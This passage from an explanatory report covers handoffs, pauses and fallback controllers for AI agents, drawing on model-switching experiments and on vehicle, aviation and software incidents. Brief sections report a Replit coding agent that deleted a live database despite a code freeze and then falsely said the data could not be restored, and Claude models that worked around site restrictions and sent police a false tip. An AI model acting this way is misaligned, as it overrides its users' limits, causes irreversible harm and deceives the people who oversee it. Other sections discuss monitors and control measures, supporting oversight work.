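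The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on simulated science experiments, from 0.423 to 0.394 on school math problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that require searching for facts. The last difference could be due to chance. On the math problems and the factual questions, the intervention only had the same model redo its answer, which may not help much even if a monitor times it well. When the researchers supplied the correct answer instead, the gain on math rose from 0.028 to 0.127. On the factual questions the gain barely changed, perhaps because the failure score already contained most of the information needed for the decision.

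A retailer would find it hard to collect this kind of training data because, for the same request, it can't issue a refund, withhold it and refer the decision to a clerk. To try all three, it would need a copy of its database and a simulated payment service. But it might not need to try every option at every point. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, running a quarter of the extra trials preserved 92% of the benefit.

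### What a second model loses by continuing the first one's work

A program may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts a fresh one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that show whether a solution works. The researchers paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

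The researchers switched models partway through each task, at seven points and in both directions. The second model always got the original task and the files as the first model had left them. In some runs it also got the full record of the first model's work, in others a summary of it, and in others neither. The table shows the share of problems solved. Each column covers the tasks on which a switch took place.

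| What the second model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch: weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Files and full record | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Files and the first model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| No switch: stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

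When a stronger model took over with the full record, its success rate was 10 percentage points lower than when it worked alone in the Claude pair, and 16 points lower in the GPT pair. The record caused part of this loss. Leaving it out raised the success rate by about 3 points for Claude and 12 for GPT, and both gains are unlikely to be due to chance. A summary raised the Claude pair's success rate by 2.5 points, but its effect on the GPT pair was too small to distinguish from chance.

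The weaker model's mistakes probably misled the stronger one. When Ganz and colleagues warned Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

In the other direction, a weaker model's solve rate was about 5 points lower without the stronger model's record. The weaker model also took more steps, probably because it had to rediscover what the stronger model had found. A summary preserved most of the record's benefit in both pairs.

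The full record was also expensive, because the second model had to process it again at every step. For the Claude pair, a handoff from weak to strong with the full record cost $1.61 per task and solved 69% of the problems. Discarding the first model's work at that point and starting the stronger model on the restored original files would have cost $0.90 and solved 79%. For the GPT pair, a fresh start would have cost more than the handoff, $0.51 against $0.36, but solved 84% instead of 68%. Ganz and colleagues calculated the figures for fresh starts by combining separate runs. A fresh start also requires undoing the first model's work, which may not be possible if, for example, a refund agent has already paid customers.

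Earlier work can sometimes help the model that takes over. On difficult web searches, a stronger GPT model that took over with the full record of a weaker model's work recovered 96% of its advantage over that model, although starting afresh would still have cost less. A list of useful web pages helps any model that takes over, but half-finished code may be based on a wrong diagnosis.

The switch points were fixed in advance, so many handoffs interrupted a model that was doing well. A company would normally switch when an agent is in trouble, and the loss on those tasks could be larger or smaller than the average.

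### When a weak agent should yield to a stronger one

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that decides when a weaker model should hand its task to a stronger agent. The system compares the weaker model's hidden states, the internal numbers it produces as it works, with those from the same model's past successes and failures. If the current states look too much like the failures, the system hands over the task, either before work begins or after any action. The stronger agent gets the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and keeps control until the end.

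The researchers tested LEASH on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, with Claude Opus 5 as the stronger agent. One weak agent, based on the open model Qwen3.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks alone. When LEASH handed off 64% of the tasks to Opus, the success rate rose to 73.7%, at $0.41 per task. Opus alone completed 72.9%, or two fewer tasks, at $0.51 per task. When the researchers handed off the same share at random, the success rate was 61.7%.

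The timing of the handoff also mattered. On the tasks that LEASH most often handed off, it succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled when the handoffs happened, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79.

About half of LEASH's 12-point lead over random handoffs came from choosing the right tasks and moments, and the rest came from supervision after the handoff. Every three steps, the software fed the stronger agent's work to the weaker model and examined the weaker model's hidden states. If they resembled past failures, the software discarded the stronger agent's next action and made it reconsider. Without this check, the success rate was 67.9%. Of the 31 tasks where the check intervened, 20 succeeded, compared with 15 without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the check's effect, but the result supports keeping some review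 after a handoff.

LEASH estimates how likely an agent is to fail, not how much intervening would help. Its designers concede that it may choose badly when both agents struggle with the same task, as in Case B. It also can't abandon a task, so in such cases it would pay for the stronger agent and still fail.

### If the successor is a person

In these experiments, every successor was available and accepted the task immediately, so the results don't measure how long a clerk needs to understand the refund queue, or whether the clerk has lost skills while the agent did the work. A handoff to a clerk may also warrant a penalty far above 0.05, on a scale where success is worth 1. A larger penalty lowers the intervention value, so the retailer should hand off less often than these experiments suggest if outcomes are otherwise similar.

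The risk that an agent will fail is different from the benefit of handing over control, whether a program or a person takes over. The retailer could estimate the benefit of its own handoffs by randomly assigning borderline cases to the agent or a clerk and comparing the results. It should exclude cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

It is less clear whether a clerk should see the agent's record. People can follow an agent's lead without noticing, as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did. But a clerk who never sees the record may spend hours working out which refunds have already gone out. A sensible compromise is to show the clerk the database's change history first and the agent's explanations later. The coding results give this some support, since a stronger model did better with the files alone than with the weaker model's full record. None of these studies tested this compromise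 on people.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A fallback procedure doesn't have to be better than the agent at the task, as long as it can reach a safe state. Control engineers build such fallbacks with the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- A complex controller does the normal work. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify that it is safe.
- A trusted controller is simple enough to verify. It keeps the system safe but may be slow or inefficient.
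- A monitor checks the state of the system and the action that the complex controller proposes.
- A switch gives control to the trusted controller if the proposed action may be unsafe.

Engineers usually treat the monitor and the switch as one component. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how this component can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. A level 3 car's minimum-risk maneuver is a similar fallback.

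The difficult part is switching early enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switch has to happen while the system is still in such a state. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it needs a margin large enough to cover the most the system could change before the next check.

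Suppose a warehouse cart has a top speed of 10 meters per second and its trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s². From top speed, the cart needs

10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 meters

to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the cart can travel another 5 meters between checks. The switch should therefore act when a cart at top speed is less than 15 meters from a wall.

A cart 15.1 meters from the wall may continue. At the next check it is 10.1 meters away, so the trusted controller brakes and the cart stops 10 centimeters short. If the designer had left out the margin and set the limit at 10 meters, the cart could continue at 10.1 meters, would start braking only at 5.1, and would hit the wall at 7 meters per second.

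The result depends on knowing how well the trusted controller works. On a wet floor that reduces braking to 4 m/s², the cart needs 12.5 meters to stop, so even the 15-meter limit is too short. A designer who plans for wet floors would set the limit at 17.5 meters, but on dry days the trusted controller would then take over sooner than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off in current systems. A switching rule calculated in advance is quick to check, but it switches control too early if the designer underestimates the range of recoverable states.

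The monitor and the trusted controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the trusted controller removes the protection. *S3A* (2012) puts the monitor and trusted controller on separate hardware, which also protects them from malicious software on the main computer. The retailer should likewise run the script that freezes refunds on a machine the agent can't change, with credentials the agent can't use.

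### A fallback that pulls fighter jets away from the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

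Here the pilot plays the role of the complex controller. According to *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a climb at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

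The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that often interrupted them would disrupt their missions. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to act. It can wait that long because the ground doesn't move and much the same maneuver works in most cases.

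The Air Force Research Laboratory developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA. In testing that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence of reliability, although a system that fails in about one of every 550 recoveries could still produce the same record.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company gave the same totals in December 2026, when it announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

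Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. Confirming that figure requires both the number of saves and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Colonel Pete Mapes faced a similar problem when the Air Force asked for a review of the halted program in 2003. The earlier study had no denominators, so Mapes obtained records of flying hours and found that pilots' slow reactions or incapacity caused most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft.

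Auto GCAS can return control to a pilot who is still unconscious, because it keeps monitoring and can intervene again. A retailer could likewise return control early to its refund agent if an equally reliable monitor stayed in place. Without one, the retailer should first make sure the agent has stopped merging households.

### Rollback, compensation, read-only mode and scripts

Software has no single maneuver that works as often as a climb does for a jet. The retailer can choose among four fallbacks:

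| Fallback | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores data to an earlier state | Changes outside the database, and good changes made since |
| Compensating transaction | Takes a new action to offset an earlier one | Effects that no later action can offset |
| Read-only mode | Allows programs to look up records but not change them | Damage already done, and deadlines |
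| Scripted workflow | Does a limited version of the task by fixed rules | Unusual cases |

Changes are easiest to roll back before the database saves them. A database can treat the steps of a merge as one transaction and save either all of them or none, so if the agent stops halfway, the database discards the partial merge. Once a merge is complete, the retailer has to restore the old records from a backup or the change history. Restoring the whole database to its state at noon would separate the two J. Morenos again, but it would also erase every order placed that afternoon. Reversing only the agent's changes is safer, if nobody has since added to the merged accounts.

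A compensating transaction leaves the first action on record and adds a second to offset it. The retailer can issue a refund if the agent charged Moreno twice, or place a new order if the agent cancelled one, though the item may have sold out. The software should normally offset a series of actions in reverse order, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. Each compensating action also needs its own identifier, as the original payment did, so that a retry can't repeat it.

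Read-only mode is usually the best first response when the damage is unclear. It stops new merges at once and lets a clerk examine the records without them changing. But it should cover every program that acts on the bad data. If the billing system can still write, its scheduled charges will go to the wrong people.

A scripted workflow keeps part of the service going. For example, a script could refund small duplicate charges and leave everything else for a clerk. Like the trusted controller, it does less than the agent but is much easier to test. The retailer should run it regularly, because a script that nobody has used for a year may no longer match the database.

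Rollback takes time, so the last safe moment to switch can come long before any harm. Suppose the refund agent starts merging 60 accounts a minute at 3 p.m., a script can reverse 20 a minute, and billing starts at 6 p.m. Each minute of merging takes three minutes to undo, so the agent has to stop by 3:45 for the script to finish before billing starts.

If the monitor checks every ten minutes, it has to allow for ten more minutes of merging and the half hour needed to undo that merging. It should therefore switch to the script if reversing the merges so far would leave less than 40 minutes before billing. At 3:30, reversing them would leave an hour, so the agent may continue. At 3:40, it would leave only 20 minutes, so the script takes over and finishes at 5:40. If the monitor had waited until 3:50, the script would still have been working 20 minutes after billing began.

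### Why sent emails and payments are different

A sent email can't be undone, because a copy is on the recipient's mail server, which the sender doesn't control, and the recipient may already have read it. If the agent has told Moreno about another customer's purchases, an apology can't make the information private again. The "undo send" button in some email programs works only because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it, which gives the sender a short veto window.

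Mistaken payments are sometimes easier to repair, because the money can be returned. But the retailer may need the recipient's consent or a bank's help to recover it, and the recipient may have spent it or closed the account. Asking the wrong J. Moreno to return $140 also inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong. Even if the retailer recovers the money, the right J. Moreno has waited longer for the refund.

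The last recoverable state for these actions is just before they are sent. The retailer can extend it with a veto window, while a separate program holds emails and payments in a queue. If a monitor detects the merged households during the window, the fallback procedure only has to freeze the queue. The delay would affect few actions if irreversible ones are as rare as Anthropic estimates, but a refund agent probably takes more of them than most agents do.

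## Investigations of incidents in which a pause or handoff failed

Tests of handoffs compare many tasks, but they usually record only whether each one succeeded or failed. Incident investigators work backward from one bad outcome, often with second-by-second recordings, and can show how the failure unfolded and where a different action would have prevented it. Investigations can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the many pauses and handoffs that end well.

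The cases that become public aren't a random sample. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing traffic, and the school district has documented 19 violations by Waymo's driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the Atlanta reports depend on someone seeing the violation happen. Austin's higher count is therefore weak evidence that the cars behave worse there.

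The quality of the evidence also varies. The official investigations of the Air France and Uber crashes described below are complete. The account of the Austin incident is preliminary, Waymo supplied most of the figures for the San Francisco blackout, and the account of the Replit incident is based largely on one customer's posts.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo runs driverless robotaxis in several US cities. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a question to a human remote assistance team. Waymo described this procedure in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released with other companies' replies to the senator's questions.

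A Waymo car requests help itself, since nobody watches the fleet for signs of trouble. Waymo's system passes the question to an available assistant who has qualified for that type of request. The assistant looks at the scene, answers the question or suggests a path, and is then free to take other requests. This takes seconds on average. The car remains in control throughout, and it usually resolves its question before anyone answers. It can also reject advice. In one example, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

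Remote assistance is therefore a kind of pause, in which the car stays in control while a person supplies one fact or suggestion. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can also drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is a brief handoff. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. If a Waymo car loses its connection to the assistants, it looks for a safe place to pull over.

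All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a trade secret and a poor measure of its cars' ability, because the cars resolve most requests without help. That is a fair objection to using the number to judge autonomy, but outsiders can't calculate how often staff give wrong answers without knowing how many answers they give.

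### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is examining a case in which an assistant gave a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary sequence for January 12, 2026:

- At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stops on an Austin street to pick up children. Its red lights are flashing and its two stop arms are out.
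- An empty Waymo car coming the other way stops for the bus. It is the first vehicle to do so.
- Three other vehicles pass the bus.
- The Waymo car asks remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- A fourth vehicle passes the bus.
- An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
- The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the vehicle behind it follows.

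There was no crash. The pause worked as designed until the answer arrived, as the car stopped, sent its question and waited. Stopping was correct, and the car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there until the bus folded its stop arms.

The NTSB has not yet explained the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Neither looks like the most likely cause. Waymo's assistants without US licenses work in the Philippines, and the delay between its US centers and its cars is typically about 150 milliseconds. The bus's stop arms were still out after the assistant replied, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

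The question may have contributed to the error because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An assistant who recognized the bus but couldn't make out the lights might answer "No". The assistant may also have seen other vehicles driving past and inferred that the signals were off. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which gives them some reason to answer quickly. These explanations are speculative until the NTSB publishes what the assistant saw and for how long.

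The case also shows the limits of a car's power to reject advice, because a second check helps only if it draws on information that the first one lacked. Markey's office treats the case as evidence against the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous suggestions. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But in Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what it had detected, and the answer removed its reason for waiting.

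A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly says "No" once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. Their errors would probably overlap, as those of Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer did, so the improvement would be smaller.

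Wrong answers from human assistants may account for only a few of the school bus violations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software defect that could cause them to pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. It said it had installed the fix by mid-November. Claims Journal reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. The public record doesn't show in how many of these incidents the car had requested human help.

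Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's record around school buses is ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. Both could be true, since the school bus incidents are a small part of all driving and hadn't injured anyone. Koopman expects an NTSB investigation of this kind to take one to two years.

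### Too many questions in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they may cross. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes the day as follows:

- From noon, some traffic signals are out, but the cars cross the affected intersections without notable trouble.
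- At about 3 p.m., Waymo begins returning some cars to their depot because its own buildings have lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. Answers slow down, and some cars remain stationary at dark intersections.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.
- The next day, Waymo resumes service except where the power is still out.

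Waymo had designed a pause that normally lasts seconds. It failed because the blackout gave many cars the same question at once, and the questions arrived faster than people could answer them. If a requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer s per minute, then after t minutes

requests waiting = (a − s) × t

and, if the staff answer the oldest requests first,

wait for the newest request = (a − s) × t ÷ s.

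Suppose 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about 4 minutes and 17 seconds.

A small increase in demand can cause a much larger increase in waiting. At 150 requests a minute, only 100 would be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest would wait 43 seconds. At 200 a minute, a third more, 600 would be waiting, six times as many. Even if requests then fell to 100 a minute, the staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

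The queue's length is limited, because a car waiting for an answer presumably doesn't send the same question again. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If all of them were waiting, 70 assistants each giving two answers a minute would reach the last car in just under six minutes. If each answer took two minutes, the last car would wait about 24 minutes. The time per answer therefore matters as much as the number of staff, and an assistant needs longer to judge a crowded intersection than an empty one.

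These rates are illustrative, but the number of assistants is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and calls from the emergency services, and each assistant may take only the types of request they are qualified for, so fewer than 70 may be free to answer questions about traffic lights. Waymo hasn't published its staffing for the night of the blackout.

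Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars nevertheless crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's filing also lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars resumed autonomous driving after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

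City officials described serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In one case, city staff waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. The SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which conflicts with Waymo's figure of 829 cars. It probably counts stops as cars, since one car can stop several times. The two sources agree on retrievals, as the SFCTA's count of at least 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

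Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been almost an hour before it did. An earlier suspension would have stopped new trips from adding to the queue, but the cars would still have had to drop off any passengers and cross dark intersections to reach a depot or parking space.

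In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could release a car that had nowhere to go. The staff needed a way to find the cars whose release would free the most others. Smith also questions whether a car that waits for help in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, should be classified as level 4, and considers level 3 arguably more accurate.

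Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Waymo also told the hearing that it had added training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

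Marking an area is probably a better remedy than doubling the staff, because the extra people would have little to do on ordinary days. It lets Waymo deal once with a condition that affects hundreds of cars. The retailer could likewise answer once if a software fault made its refund agent ask 400 times whether a missing order number is acceptable. But cars in a blackout now cross more intersections without a human check, just when the streets are most disorderly. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to cross, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

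### Air France 447

In San Francisco, help came too slowly. On Air France flight 447, a person took control almost immediately, and everyone on board still died. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders and published its final report in 2012. Times are in UTC:

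- At about 2:02 a.m., the captain leaves the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remain.
- At 2:10:05, ice crystals have blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes the controls within seconds and pulls the nose up.
- Over the next minute, the aircraft climbs from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and loses speed. A stall warning sounds, meaning that the wings are about to lose lift. The airspeed readings become valid again.
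- At about 2:11:40, the other co-pilot announces that he is taking control. The first takes it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returns to the cockpit.
- At 2:14:28, the recordings end as the aircraft hits the Atlantic.

The designers intended the autopilot to hand control to trained pilots whenever its instrument readings became unreliable. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives pilots fixed settings for pitch and thrust, but they didn't start it. The BEA concluded that they never recognized that the aircraft had stalled.

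The pilot responded faster than most drivers do in a simulator, so this was an excellent takeover by response time, the measure that driving researchers use most. But the crew received control without an explanation. They knew that the airspeed readings had failed and had to work out which instruments they could still trust. The loss of airspeed data had also switched off the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling, which made the aircraft easier to mishandle than they were used to.

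The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot who relied on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

For a few seconds it was also unclear who was flying. The sidesticks on an A330 aren't mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. This is one reason a handoff needs the recipient's explicit acceptance.

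The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, because the autopilot did nearly all the flying at that height and handed over only when conditions had become unusual. The BEA also reviewed earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions, and those crews kept control, so an abrupt handoff doesn't make a crash inevitable. But a system that depends on surprised people responding well every time will eventually fail.

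### The Uber test car in Tempe

The Air France crew had more than four minutes. On March 18, 2018, an alarm in an Uber test car gave its operator a fifth of a second. The car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board, when it struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road, as the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, sets out the last seconds:

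| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects the pedestrian but doesn't recognize a person. It then keeps changing its classification, for example from vehicle to bicycle. |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognizes the danger of a collision, but its design delays hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends. The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow down. |
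| 0.02 seconds before | The safety driver takes the steering wheel. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The safety driver brakes. |

At about 40 miles per hour, the car traveled less than 4 meters between the alarm and the impact. People in takeover studies take 2.7 seconds on average to respond, so no driver could have used this warning. Uber's engineers had feared that the car would brake for harmless objects, and they relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. But the system didn't warn the driver during the second in which it held back from braking.

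The main safeguard was the safety driver rather than the alarm. The driver was supposed to watch the road throughout and intervene without a prompt, much like the driver of a level 2 car. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the driver failed to do this because they were distracted by a phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had arranged for the car's factory-installed emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

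An alarm three seconds earlier might have saved the pedestrian, but the company would still have been relying on one person to watch a machine that almost never needed help. The NTSB has also found that drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system for consumer cars.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A fallback procedure doesn't rely on people who may be surprised or distracted, but it can be wrong for the situation. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

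The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the car had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. The car then pulled over, which is sensible after many side impacts because it gets the car out of traffic, but was disastrous with a person underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after certain collisions.

The fallback procedure worked as intended, and the failure occurred because the software assessed the situation incorrectly. After the car detected a collision, its software was less reliable than usual at assessing what had just happened, yet it used that assessment to choose the car's next movement. A Simplex fallback has the same weakness because it depends on its monitor.

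The response to another collision was more cautious. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car struck a student, braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. The student reported minor injuries. The pause came after the dangerous moment, so a person had time to look and take part in the decision to move the car. This arrangement depends on somebody being free to answer, as the events in San Francisco showed, and a stationary car has risks of its own. But those risks are usually easier to judge than the consequences of driving on after an unexplained impact.

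### Software agents that nobody stopped in time

Some kind of transfer or pause began in the car and aircraft incidents, but no pause happened in the best-known incidents with software agents.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

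Lemkin wanted the agent to get his approval before every change, but the requirement was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had credentials that let it delete the database, and no software blocked the command until he approved it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Separating the databases is the stronger protection because it limits what the agent can reach.

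The agent's false statement about the rollback could have caused a second loss if Lemkin had believed it. A person who takes over after a failure often has nobody to ask except the agent that caused it. Lemkin's account is detailed and Replit accepted responsibility, but the evidence is limited because no independent investigator published a reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken, including submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

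One case shows how long such an action can go unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder through their website, according to journalist Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, that one of its models had sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but a veto window of any practical length would have closed long before anyone looked.

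Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Revoking access on this scale doesn't require anyone to recognize a bad action in time, which suits automated tests that usually run unattended. It also makes the tests less realistic, since agents in real use do reach live websites. A company whose agent needs the web to do its job can't cut off access this way, and would have to allow only particular sites or hold every submitted form for approval.

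### Seven types of handoff failure

The cases support most of the ways in which a handoff could plausibly go wrong, though some of the evidence comes from pauses.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Supporting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | The person gets control when no action can prevent the harm | Tempe |
| No context | The person gets control without learning what is happening | Air France 447 |
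| Nobody available | No qualified person is free to respond | San Francisco blackout (a pause) |
| Wrong judgment | The person responds in time but makes the wrong decision | Austin (a pause), Air France 447 |
| Unclear who is in control | Two people act at once, or each leaves it to the other | Air France 447, for a few seconds |
| Unsuitable fallback | The fixed procedure makes the situation worse | Cruise; arguably the cars that waited in San Francisco's intersections |
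| Premature hand-back | The automation gets control back before the problem is solved | **No case here** |

Several failures can occur together, and fixing one may not be enough. The Air France crew probably made the wrong decisions because they lacked context. More time would have helped only if it had let them work out that the aircraft had stalled. In San Francisco, the staff shortage did so much harm because the cars were waiting where they blocked traffic. A car parked at the curb could have waited twenty minutes without delaying an ambulance.

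Waymo hadn't taken its cars off the road, so its school bus recall isn't an example of a premature hand-back, even though most of the violations came after the company had declared its fix complete. Koopman reports that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. After the blackout, Waymo kept service suspended in the areas that still had no power, which is the kind of condition a hand-back needs. The evidence for premature hand-backs is weaker than for the other types, but they remain a reasonable concern, since the early Electric Elves agents caused trouble by taking decisions back from their users after five minutes.

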